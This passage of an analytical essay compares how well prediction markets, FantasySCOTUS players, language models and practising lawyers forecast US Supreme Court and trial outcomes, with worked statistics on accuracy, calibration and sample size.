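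A small comparison had the opposite problem, because the expert made his forecasts later than the crowd. Blackman (2011), in *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, compared the crowd's forecasts for the last 14 cases of the term with those of Tom Goldstein, the founder of the news site SCOTUSblog. The crowd had made its forecasts months earlier, while Goldstein made his near the end of the term, partly by working out who was writing each opinion. Blackman reported that the crowd got 11 cases right (79 percent) and Goldstein got 9 (64 percent).

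Goldstein made no forecast in two of the 14 cases, and Blackman counted both as misses. Goldstein was right in nine of the other 12, or 75 percent. The crowd was right in nine to eleven of those 12, depending on how it did in the two Goldstein skipped, so it led by at most two cases. The crowd deserves some credit for matching a leading specialist while forecasting earlier in the case, but 12 cases are too few to show which was the better forecaster.

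### The crowd's record in recent terms

The contest's yearly results are less impressive when compared with the reversal rate. The crowd got 81 percent of cases right in the 2021 term and 75 percent in 2022, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*. By Ballotpedia's count, the Court reversed 81.8 percent of the time in the 2021 term, so predicting reversal in every case that term would have worked about as well as the crowd's forecasts.

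*Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that the crowd was right in 42 of 55 cases (76.36 percent) in the 2024 term. The term before, the crowd was right in 83.05 percent of cases. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size.

Stiglitz calculates that always predicting reversal would have been right for 73 percent of cases and 65 percent of votes in the 2024 term. The crowd was right about roughly 80 percent of votes, so it beat this simple rule by about 15 points on votes but only three on outcomes, or two cases. The experts of 2002 also had trouble turning knowledge of individual justices into correct predictions of outcomes, though the crowd did beat the rule. The crowd was also six points less accurate on case outcomes than Stiglitz's language model.

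The best individual player did far better than the crowd. The 2024 winner, a Russian master's student in political science with no legal training, scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which at ten points a vote means predicting 98 percent of votes correctly. The winner relied mainly on oral argument, especially friendly questions, since justices rarely help the side they will vote against. The winner thought technical cases about the wording of statutes were the hardest, because the justices often arrive at the argument without firm opinions. The score is good evidence that forecasters don't need a legal education. It is weaker evidence of how well anyone can forecast at the time of argument, because players can revise their predictions until the ruling, and the winner of any contest is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled.

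Blackman does not appear to have published the crowd's score for the 2025 term. In *Justice Alito*, an April 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that interest in the league has faded and that he keeps it going mostly as a novelty. One reason he gives is that the Court has become more predictable since the recent appointments, so people care less about who will win than about how the Court will explain the result. Participation had already fallen from 1,951 players in the 2013 term to 621 in 2016.

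### When the best players agree and are wrong

In May 2018, three crowds differed on how likely the Supreme Court was to affirm the ruling in *Gill v. Whitford*, in which a lower court had struck down Wisconsin's legislative map as a partisan gerrymander. *Tea Leaves II* (Wang, 2018) reported estimates of 65 percent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 53 percent on FantasySCOTUS and 43 percent on the betting market PredictIt.

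Wang then picked out 13 FantasySCOTUS players with strong records, much as Katz and colleagues had done. They had been right in about 77 percent of that term's cases, and 11 of them expected the Court to affirm. If their mistakes had been independent and both outcomes had been equally likely beforehand, an 11–2 split would have put the odds in favor of affirming at more than 50,000 to one. The next month, the Court unanimously vacated the ruling because the challengers had not shown standing to sue.

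The 11 players had presumably focused on what the justices thought of gerrymandering, but the Court avoided the question. Of the three crowds, only PredictIt, where people had money at stake, gave the actual outcome a better than even chance. One case is not enough reason to prefer markets, but it shows why a lopsided vote among good forecasters should not make anyone nearly certain.

### Trading on the tariff case

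In a prediction market, people who disagree with the price can profit if they are right. If a contract that pays $1 when the government wins costs 40 cents, someone who thinks the government has a 50 percent chance of winning expects to make 10 cents on each one. Buying pushes the price up. People who know more, or feel surer, can buy more, so their views affect the price more without anyone having to select them.

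Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, could bet on the tariff dispute starting September 2, 2025, a week before the Court agreed to hear it. They eventually wagered more than $10 million on whether the justices would rule in favor of the tariffs. Through September and October, the price on Polymarket implied a 40 to 50 percent chance of such a ruling, and Kalshi's price was at times somewhat lower. Neither price moved much when the two sides filed their briefs.

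Oral argument lowered the government's chances. They stood at about 40 percent on the morning of November 5, fell as low as 18 percent while the government's lawyer was still speaking and before the challengers had begun, and settled at around 25 percent on both exchanges. They rose to the mid-30s in early 2026 as the wait for a ruling continued, then fell back before the government lost on February 20.

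Traders had clearly learned something from the argument that improved their forecast. A forecast of 40 percent has a squared gap of 0.16 when the government loses, while a forecast of 25 percent has a gap of about 0.06. Someone who knew only that the Court reverses in about 70 percent of cases would have had a gap of 0.49. Reporters who attended the argument also thought the justices seemed skeptical, but they and the traders had heard the same questions, so their agreement is not two independent pieces of evidence.

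The ruling is very weak evidence about whether 25 percent was the right number. At that price, traders should expect the government to win one time in four, so a government victory would not have proved them wrong either. The government's defeat was 75 percent likely if the market was right and 50 percent likely if the case was really a coin toss, so the result favors the market's estimate by only 1.5 to one.

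Testing a market's calibration takes many cases. To measure how often a 25-cent contract pays out, with a standard error of five percentage points, we would need about 75 separate cases priced near 25 cents. The Court decides about 60 cases a year, and only some of them would be priced near 25 cents.

### What studies of other markets suggest

Researchers have scored very large numbers of prediction-market contracts, but apparently not Supreme Court contracts as a group. The closest evidence comes from politics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzes 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its subject categories include sports, politics and weather but not law.

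Le fitted a curve that converts a price p into the frequency with which such contracts actually paid out:

logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Prices are well calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1, and too close to 50 percent if b is above 1. In political markets, b was above 1 at almost every time horizon, and was 1.73 for trades made on Kalshi more than a month before the outcome. Polymarket prices showed the same tendency.

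If the tariff contract behaved like a typical political one, and we ignore the small correction from a, a 25-cent price more than a month before the ruling meant a chance of about 13 percent. We don't know whether it did. Le found that the pattern differs greatly by subject. Short-term weather prices, for example, were too extreme, so a correction estimated from elections could make a court forecast worse.

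Studies of elections disagree about how accurate the markets are. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that both exchanges forecast the national presidential race more accurately than every model based on polls. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University found Polymarket to be the least accurate market in their study, followed by Kalshi. They suggested that traders were following one another, which would bring back the problem of shared mistakes, since a trader who copies the price adds no information to it.

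### Thin trading

Most Supreme Court cases attract far less money than the tariff dispute did. In spring 2026, Struct's *Scotus Markets*, a tally of Polymarket trading, listed a contract on whether the Court would rule for the weedkiller maker Monsanto. Its price implied a 53 percent chance, but only five people had traded it, for a total of $590. A contract on whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission had 50 traders and $14,500 in trades.

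A lawyer who knew better would have had little reason to correct the Monsanto price, because the expected profit was small for the work of reading the briefs. If the true chance was 70 percent, 500 contracts at 53 cents would cost $265 and bring an expected profit of $85, assuming that anyone was willing to sell that many. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) argues that both theory and experience show that markets become more accurate with more bettors. The elections study found that light trading also reduced accuracy in Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days.

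Prices are therefore most trustworthy for famous cases, on which a client can already find plenty of expert opinion. Exchanges choose which cases to list, so even a long record of accurate prices would cover only part of the docket. FantasySCOTUS has lost popularity, but it did produce forecasts for a whole term.

### What a contract pays for

A market price is a forecast of whether a contract will pay, which can differ from a forecast of which side will win if the Court decides the case. Suppose the Court has a 10 percent chance of dismissing a case without deciding it, and each side is equally likely to win if it does decide. A $1 contract that pays only if the petitioner wins is then worth 45 cents. Someone might think this price conflicts with a model's 50 percent chance of reversal, but the two forecasts are consistent if the model's figure assumes the Court decides the case.

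The tariff contract was relatively simple to settle, because it depended on whether the Court would rule in favor of the tariffs, and the justices held that the emergency-powers law did not authorize them. *Gill* would have been harder. A contract on "reversal" should have paid out, since the Court vacated the ruling, but a contract on whether the Court would "uphold Wisconsin's map" could have been disputed, because the justices never decided whether the map was lawful.

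Kalshi and Polymarket sometimes settle the same question differently. In bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl, Polymarket counted her dancing on stage as a performance, while Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds (Bloomberg Law, *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions*, 2026). Court opinions leave at least as much room for dispute, so it helps to read the contract's terms before using a legal market's price.

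*Predicting the future of futures prediction markets* (Rose, 2026) lists insider trading among the industry's unsettled problems. Supreme Court justices and their clerks know the provisional result of a case within days of the argument, often months before the public does. If one of them traded, or tipped off someone who did, the market price would become more accurate. But it would no longer be a forecast from public information, and its record would not show how well outsiders can predict the Court.

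## Language models forecasting recent Supreme Court terms

A language model can read the briefs and argument transcript of every case in a term, including cases too obscure to attract many traders. In two tests on recent terms, language models predicted case outcomes with up to 82 percent accuracy, about the same as the FantasySCOTUS crowd. But someone who knew only how often the Court reverses and which justices usually vote together could achieve much of that accuracy.

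### Prompts, fine-tuning and training cutoffs

A language model learns a good deal about legal doctrine and the justices' past opinions by training to predict text. The simplest way to get a forecast is to give the model the documents in a case and ask for one. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which three commercial legal platforms received the petition, the main briefs, part of the record and the argument transcript in *Chatrie*, the cellphone-location case. Each platform was prompted to check for threshold problems such as standing, set out the governing law, and then predict each justice's vote and give a short reason.

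All three platforms predicted that Chatrie would win, by votes of 5–4, 5–4 and 7–2. Twelve days after these predictions appeared, the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. The law firm Dorsey (2026) lists Alito, Thomas and Barrett as the dissenters, so each platform got one justice wrong. The platforms did better than the reporters who thought the argument favored the government, but each platform was run only once, on a single case.

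The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on past cases to predict votes. Fine-tuning teaches the model how often the Court reverses, while a model that is only prompted has to rely on what it learned about reversal rates in its original training.

With either method, the model's training cutoff matters. This is the date when its original training text ends. If the Court decided a case before the cutoff, the model may have read about the ruling and could be recalling it rather than forecasting. The *Chatrie* prompt included an instruction to use only the uploaded documents, but the National Law Review acknowledges that nobody can be sure the platforms followed it, so it published the results before the ruling. If a model can search the web, it could also find rulings issued after its cutoff.

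### How Stiglitz's model works

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights (adjustable numbers), on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The training and test sets together contain about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the 2024 term began, so its original training could not have included that term's decisions.

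Irrelevant detail in long documents can mislead Stiglitz's model, so other language models first extract the main points, including the legal issue, the consequences of choosing one rule over another, and how often each justice questioned each side. Stiglitz's model then uses these points, rather than the briefs themselves, to estimate the probability that a justice will vote to reverse, taking one justice and one case at a time.

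Nine thousand votes are very few for adjusting 70 billion weights, so Stiglitz used a method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the corrected table is

W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns and an r of 16, the method learns about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. This makes training cheap (three to four hours on one processor).

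The nine probabilities then have to become one forecast for the case. Stiglitz simulates the vote 10,000 times and counts how often a majority reverses. If all nine justices have a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse and they vote independently, a majority reverses 73 percent of the time. If they always vote together, it reverses only 60 percent of the time. Real justices are somewhere in between, so the simulation includes a shared influence on their votes. In the standard form of this method, justice i votes to reverse when

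√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the justice's probability of voting to reverse, M is a random number that all nine justices share in that trial, and eᵢ is a random number for that justice alone. Both random numbers come from a standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) is the point on the curve below which a share pᵢ of draws fall. The value of ρ, from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the votes move together. Stiglitz chose it using validation data.

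Stiglitz used frontier language models to extract the features, and this step is a possible source of leakage. If the models' training text included news of the 2024 term's rulings, their descriptions of what was at stake may have hinted at the result. Leaving press commentary out of the inputs would not prevent this. The test was also a backtest, run after the term had ended. Stiglitz has since used a version of the model to post live forecasts for the 2025 term, which is a better test.

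### The 2024 term

Stiglitz also reran two older models on the same term: the random forest that Katz's team had tested on two centuries of cases, and a simplified version of the 2002 contest's model.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes predicted correctly | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Random forest | 68% | 75% |
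| Random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| 2002 model, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |

The older models did about as well on outcomes as the rule of always predicting reversal. Stiglitz's model was right in 46 of 56 cases, five more than the rule. Its precision and recall figures show that it predicted "affirm" in nine cases and was right in seven, so it gained seven cases over the rule and lost two. If those nine predictions had been coin tosses, a split at least as lopsided as 7–2 would have occurred 18 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model beats the rule.

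With 56 cases, an accuracy of 82 percent has a standard error of

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) = 0.051

or about five percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is twice that, which gives a range from 72 to 92 percent. The crowd's 76 percent is well inside it.

Comparing the model directly with the crowd is more informative because they forecast nearly the same cases. The model got 46 cases right and the crowd got 42, which suggests a lead of about four. The evidence for the model would be strongest if the two had disagreed on only four cases and the model had been right in all four. Even then, if two forecasters were equally good, one of them would be right in all four disagreements one time in eight. More disagreements with the same lead would be weaker evidence, so a four-case lead could not be statistically significant however often the two agreed.

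The model's lead may also have been smaller than four cases. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by the size of the majority, the model was right in 44 and the crowd in 42. The published figures are also not entirely consistent, because the model's accuracy on unanimous decisions implies that it missed three, but a footnote names five.

We would need about 320 cases to reliably detect a true gap of six points, even if the model and the crowd disagreed on only 15 percent of them. That is more than five terms. By then the Court's membership might have changed, and the model would be out of date.

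The model made its forecasts earlier than the crowd did, and the extra time and access to commentary may explain the crowd's six-point lead on individual votes. The model still matched the crowd's final accuracy on outcomes, which makes it useful to a client who needs a forecast soon after argument.

### When the model is confident

The model's Brier score for case outcomes was 0.16. A forecast that gave every case a 71 percent chance of reversal, the long-run rate, would have scored about 0.20. For individual votes, the model scored 0.17, compared with about 0.23 for a forecast that gave every vote the term's average chance of reversal.

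Stiglitz describes 0.17 as close to the scores of human superforecasters, but Brier scores on different questions are hard to compare. If a court reversed 95 percent of the time, for example, someone who knew only that rate could score about 0.05 by giving every case a 95 percent chance of reversal.

Stiglitz checked calibration by sorting the votes into ten groups by predicted probability and comparing each group's forecasts with how often the justices voted to reverse. The average gap was about six percentage points. At the case level, the forecasts if anything understated the chance of reversal, averaging 65 percent in a term when the Court reversed 73 percent of the time. Yet the model predicted six more reversals than the 41 that occurred, because even a 55 percent chance of reversal counts as a prediction to reverse.

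The model was right in every case where it was at least 75 percent confident. This is the most useful result for someone deciding when to defer to it, but it rests on few cases. Stiglitz found that the case probabilities roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which would put about 14 cases above 75 percent. Even with a perfect record on 14 cases, the true error rate could be almost 20 percent.

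### What oral argument added

To measure the value of oral argument, Stiglitz retrained the model without it. The new model got 40 cases right instead of 46, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have. It predicted "affirm" seven times and was right three times. The model's whole advantage in predicting outcomes therefore came from oral argument, and someone forecasting before oral argument would have done as well by always predicting reversal.

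Some of that six-case difference could be luck, but Kaufman and colleagues had found much the same with a different kind of model and earlier terms.

Adding the oral argument raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but by little or nothing for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson may simply reveal their views when they ask questions, since they were about as predictable as their colleagues without the argument data. For Gorsuch, accuracy without the argument was only about 55 percent, which suggests to Stiglitz that his votes depend on considerations that the other case facts capture poorly.

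Oral argument improved forecasts in criminal procedure, First Amendment, due process and union cases, but not in cases on economic activity or civil rights. A lawyer could use this pattern to decide when to wait for the hearing before advising a client, though each area has few cases.

People can also predict the outcome of a case by counting the questions each side gets at oral argument. Shortly after joining the Court, Chief Justice Roberts published a study of 28 cases in which the side that received more questions lost 86 percent of the time. Stiglitz points out that such a count has no baseline. If someone could already forecast most of those cases from the briefs, the questions added less information than the 86 percent suggests.

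Feldman's study of the 2025 term is designed to make that comparison. It tests how many words and speaking turns the justices directed at each side against the justices' ideological scores, combinations of the two, and the rule of always choosing the petitioner, which has historically been right at least 66 percent of the time. Feldman also describes cases where anyone could have predicted the outcome from the argument. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, for example, the justices' questions correctly suggested that the conservative majority would weaken the Voting Rights Act.

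Forecasting the Court's reasoning is different from forecasting who will win. *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, from Feldman's newsletter Legalytics, compares the transcripts of 57 cases from that term with the final opinions, and scores each case out of 100 on how closely the opinion followed the issues and distinctions the justices had raised at argument. The average score was 88.6. Whoever assigned the scores had already read the opinions, so the scores are not forecasts. But they suggest that a lawyer who wants to know what the Court might say, as well as who will win, should study the points the justices kept returning to.

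Narrow disputes about statutes and procedure had some of the highest scores. *Callais* and the case over the president's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, had some of the lowest, at 84.8. The Court's reasoning in politically charged cases was therefore somewhat harder to predict from the argument, even where the winner was no harder to predict.

### Cases and justices that were easier to predict

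Stiglitz's results by subject differ from those of the 2002 contest. The 2002 model did badly in cases about judicial power, but Stiglitz's model, which draws on the briefs, was right in 11 of 12. It was also right in all eight civil rights cases. It did worst in criminal procedure, where it was right in six of ten cases.

Stiglitz considers whether the model did worse in criminal procedure because the law there is less settled, or because defendants facing prison are more willing to pursue cases they are unlikely to win. The gap could also be luck. The model was right in six of ten criminal procedure cases and 11 of 12 judicial power cases. If it were equally accurate in both areas, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in seven. This evidence alone does not give a lawyer enough reason to distrust the model in criminal cases.

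Sotomayor and Jackson were the easiest justices to predict, with 86 percent of each one's votes predicted correctly. Roberts followed at 77 percent and Kavanaugh at 74, while Alito was lowest at 67. In 2002 the experts had been most accurate on the most liberal and most conservative justices, but in the 2024 term only the most liberal were easy to predict. Stiglitz thinks this is partly because many of the Court's hard cases divide the conservative justices.

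*Thompson v. United States* shows how predicting votes from justices' ideology can go wrong. The defendant had been convicted under a law against false statements to a federal bank regulator, and argued that statements could be misleading without being false. The model predicted that Thomas and Alito would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to overturn it, perhaps because they also favor reading statutes literally.

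Sotomayor's lead over four of the conservatives was statistically significant by the usual standard. But there are 36 pairs of justices, and one or two would be expected to pass that test by chance.

The model was most accurate on the cases the Court decided in June, which are often the most controversial. It got 90 percent of them right, compared with 67 percent of those decided from March to May. Many controversial cases divide the justices along familiar lines, so a model can forecast them without resolving a difficult legal question. The model was right in eight of the nine cases that ended 6–3. Nobody knows when a case is argued that the ruling will come in June, but if the case is still undecided when June begins, a forecaster might reasonably give the model's forecast more weight.

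The model did worst when the Court unanimously affirmed the lower court, identifying only one of six such cases. Stiglitz thinks that technical disputes gave it only a weak signal, so it defaulted to predicting reversal, the outcome in most cases. A lawyer who can tell that a lower court's ruling is plainly right might improve these forecasts.

The crowd matched the model's accuracy on the 9–0, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions. Both did poorly on the ten 7–2 decisions, of which the model predicted six correctly and the crowd five. If they also got the same cases wrong, averaging their forecasts would help little.

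### Language models without fine-tuning

Most lawyers will use a general-purpose model rather than fine-tune their own. Stiglitz reports that Amit Haim and colleagues, in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), prompted several such models to predict the 2023 term. The models predicted 76 to 82 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 83 percent for the FantasySCOTUS crowd. In a term of 59 cases, the best model would have been about one case behind the crowd.

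That is impressive for models with no special training, but the best of several scores partly reflects luck. A lawyer choosing a model beforehand should expect a score nearer the middle of the range. The 2023 term ended in the summer of 2024, so the training text of a model with a later cutoff could include the results.

*Predicting the Court*, by Hayley Stillwell and Sean Harrington, largely avoids the cutoff problem. It tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term, which opened after all four had been released. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that ordinary measures of accuracy overstated the models' ability, because many of the correctly predicted votes followed the Court's usual ideological alignment.

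A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a forecaster always predicts that the six conservative justices will vote for one side and the three liberals for the other, and that the conservatives' side will win. In 20 cases the Court divides this way, and the forecaster gets all nine votes right in each. In another 20 the Court votes unanimously for the predicted winner, and the forecaster gets six right in each. The forecaster has then predicted every winner and 300 of 360 votes (83 percent) correctly, but has wrongly predicted a split in 20 cases and may not have understood any of the 40.

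Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow and often technical grounds. The best FantasySCOTUS players had made a similar mistake in *Gill v. Whitford*. Stiglitz's model also seems to have predicted dissents that didn't occur, since it averaged more than two wrong votes per unanimous case.

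To find out whether a model understands a case, we should look closely at cases where the justices depart from their usual alignments. Lawyers may help most in these cases, by noticing a procedural problem that would let the Court avoid the main question. Neither study tested whether lawyers do this better than the models.

Justice Sotomayor worried in April 2026 that successful AI forecasts meant the justices were "way too predictable" and might not be opening their minds enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. She was one of the two justices whose votes were easiest for Stiglitz's model to predict. But the models' errors in the 2025 term suggest that the Court divided less predictably than their forecasts implied.

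### *The Economist*'s SCOTUSbot

*The Economist* has published forecasts before rulings since 2025. Its tool, SCOTUSbot, uses a language model to imitate each justice based on their votes, speeches and writings, then predicts how the nine will vote.

SCOTUSbot forecast the outcome of *Trump v. Barbara*, a challenge to the president's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Working from the briefs, it predicted that the administration would lose 5–4 or 6–3, according to The Economist's *Our prediction for how SCOTUS will rule on birthright citizenship* (2026). By late May, after the argument, it predicted an 8–1 loss. Ballotpedia's *Federal judicial vacancy count released for July 2026* (2026) reports that the administration lost 6–3. The argument may have made the likely winner clearer, but the later forecast was further from the actual vote.

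The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) gives two more forecasts from SCOTUSbot: that the president would lose the dispute over Lisa Cook, and that he would win the power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. Both were right about the winner. 2 News (2026) reports that the Court let Cook keep her job for now and held that the president could fire the leaders of other independent agencies.

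These three correct forecasts were made before the decisions, and always predicting a win for the administration would have got two of the three wrong. But informed observers expected much the same results. Feldman notes that a *Washington Post* analysis before the *Barbara* argument rated the administration's chances as extremely low. A tool that agrees with the experts in famous cases might save a client some money, but the client learns little about whether to trust the tool when it disagrees with them.

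Good Judgment Open set up its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* to make a broader comparison possible, inviting the public to compete against language models on prominent cases of the term. On a question about *Barbara* (Good Judgment Open, 2025), the crowd gave a 73 percent chance before argument that the Court would not uphold the order as it applied to children of undocumented immigrants. That forecast has a squared gap of 0.07. SCOTUSbot's published forecast for the case was a vote count, which can't be scored the same way without treating the prediction as certain.

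The crowd's question would also have closed as "No" if the Court had decided the case without ruling on the order's legality, so the 73 percent included the chance of a procedural ruling. A fair comparison of SCOTUSbot and the crowd would need probabilities from both on identically worded questions.

### General forecasting tournaments

Language models have also competed with people in forecasting tournaments on politics, economics and other events. These tournaments have far more questions than a Supreme Court term has cases, so they can detect smaller differences between forecasters.

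*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets and statistical series. Models and people forecast before the answers exist, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. The first comparison tested models against members of the public and superforecasters, and the superforecasters beat the best model of the time.

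The next year, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's general crowd but worse scores than its expert forecasters. This is broadly consistent with the court results, where models of similar age did about as well as a crowd that anyone could join. Neither Stiglitz nor Stillwell and Harrington compared their models with a panel of Supreme Court specialists.

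Models beat people by a wider margin in a third tournament. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 compared 30 new ventures in pairs and ranked them by how much money each would raise from the public. The researchers recorded the forecasts before the fundraising ended, and asked two groups of people to rank the same ventures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither pooling the forecasts nor combining people with models did better than the best single model.

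This last finding bears on whether to average a lawyer's forecast with a model's. If the model is much better and the lawyer's errors add mostly noise, averaging them can make the forecast worse. But someone choosing one model beforehand might have picked a weaker one, and an average would have protected against that.

Results from these tournaments apply only partly to courts. Forecasters can start from the current price when a question comes from a prediction market, and from recent values when they forecast a statistical series. Most Supreme Court cases have neither. But few other institutions publish as much about how each decision-maker has voted and reasoned.

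Developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies with stronger ones. Experts beat the best models in 2024 and 2025, but that result doesn't show who would win now, and newer models could score higher than the 82 percent reached on past terms. They may read technical cases better and predict fewer splits that don't occur. They will also have later training cutoffs, so the 2023 and 2024 terms are no longer a clean test for them. The most convincing evidence will come from forecasts made before the Court rules.

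## How well practising lawyers predict cases

Trial lawyers forecast their own cases, unlike most of the experts in the 2002 Supreme Court contest, who were professors forecasting other people's. Clients rely on their lawyers' forecasts when deciding whether to settle. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers across the United States to choose a case they expected to go to trial in the next six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of getting that result or better. The researchers telephoned after the case ended to find out the result.

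### Confidence before trial

The 481 lawyers in the final sample gave themselves, on average, a 64 percent chance of reaching their goal, and 57 percent of them did. The errors were larger among the least and most confident lawyers. The 65 who put their chances at 45 percent or lower gave an average estimate of 27 percent but succeeded 48 percent of the time. Lawyers who said between 46 and 65 percent were about right. Those who gave higher estimates were overconfident, and those who said 86 percent or more succeeded only 70 percent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

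From the least to the most confident group, each ten-point rise in confidence came with a rise of only three or four points in the success rate. A client whose lawyer is 90 percent sure should therefore expect a chance nearer 70 percent, and a client whose lawyer is pessimistic may have close to an even chance. If the 65 least confident lawyers had all said 27 percent, their Brier score would have been about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by all saying 50 percent.

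The errors also depended on which side the lawyer represented.

| Lawyers for | Average stated chance | Reached the goal | Later said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendants | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendants | 50% | 44% | 60% |

Civil plaintiffs' lawyers accounted for about two thirds of the overall gap between confidence and success. Civil defense lawyers were just as confident on average, but their confidence nearly matched their success rate.

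Experience made no difference. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63 percent confident and 55 percent successful, while those with less experience were 65 percent confident and 57 percent successful. But an earlier Dutch study by Marijke Malsch, described by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Lawyers may learn more from handling many similar cases than from years in practice.

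The researchers also tried a remedy that had worked in laboratory studies. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. These lawyers were exactly as confident as the others, at 64.3 percent, though 18 of them listed no reasons.

These lawyers predicted whether they would meet a target they had set themselves, not how a court would rule. About 59 percent of the cases settled out of court, and a settlement can meet both sides' minimum targets. The sample shrank from 859 lawyers to 481, mainly because courts postponed trials beyond the end of the study, and the postponed cases may have turned out differently. Nobody ran a model on the same cases, so the study can't show whether one would have done better.

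### Settlement offers that lawyers and clients refused

A refused settlement offer is also evidence of what a lawyer and client expected from a trial. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) collected 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after both sides had stated their settlement terms. They counted a "decision error" whenever a side did no better than it would have done by accepting its opponent's last offer.

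Plaintiffs made such errors in 61.2 percent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made them in 24.3 percent, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. The table shows the average offer, award and demand for each type of result, with a weighted average in the last row.

| Who made the error | Share of cases | Defendant's last offer | Award | Plaintiff's last demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
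| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $48,700 | $5,700 | $565,800 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $222,400 | $1,910,900 | $770,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $467,800 | $918,600 |
| All cases | 100% | about $112,000 | about $536,000 | about $667,000 |

A litigant can make an error in this sense without forecasting badly. For example, a plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning $300,000 has a claim worth $90,000 on average. Turning down a $50,000 offer is reasonable if the trial costs less than $40,000, but it will count as an error whenever the plaintiff loses, which is 70 percent of the time.

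The last row of the table suggests that many of the real refusals were gambles of this kind. On average, plaintiffs received about $424,000 more per case than defendants had offered, and defendants paid about $131,000 less than plaintiffs had demanded. Before legal fees, refusing paid off on average for both sides, even though one side made an error in 85 percent of the cases. A few huge awards pull these averages up, and most plaintiffs would still have been better off settling. The 61 percent figure is good evidence of how often plaintiffs regret going to trial, but weak evidence that their lawyers misjudge the odds.

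The lawyer's background seemed to matter less than the type of case. The final statistical model included the type of case and whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it, but none of the lawyers' characteristics, such as experience, law school or firm size. Plaintiffs erred in 81 percent of medical malpractice cases and 44 percent of contract cases. Plaintiffs whose lawyer also worked as a mediator erred less often, in 48.5 percent of cases, but that sample covers a different period, and clients who choose such lawyers may be more willing to settle on sensible terms.

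The mediator Jeff Trueman objects that some lawyers don't define success by money and would try the same cases again. The same is surely true of some clients, but these other goals probably explain few of the errors. Kiser and colleagues cite an earlier study of California trials in which only three of 735 attorneys mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial.

### Why the missing settlements matter

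Most civil cases settle, and nobody can know what a trial would have awarded in them. Leaving them out of a study makes lawyers look worse at predicting than they are, because a case is more likely to reach trial when the two sides disagree about its value.

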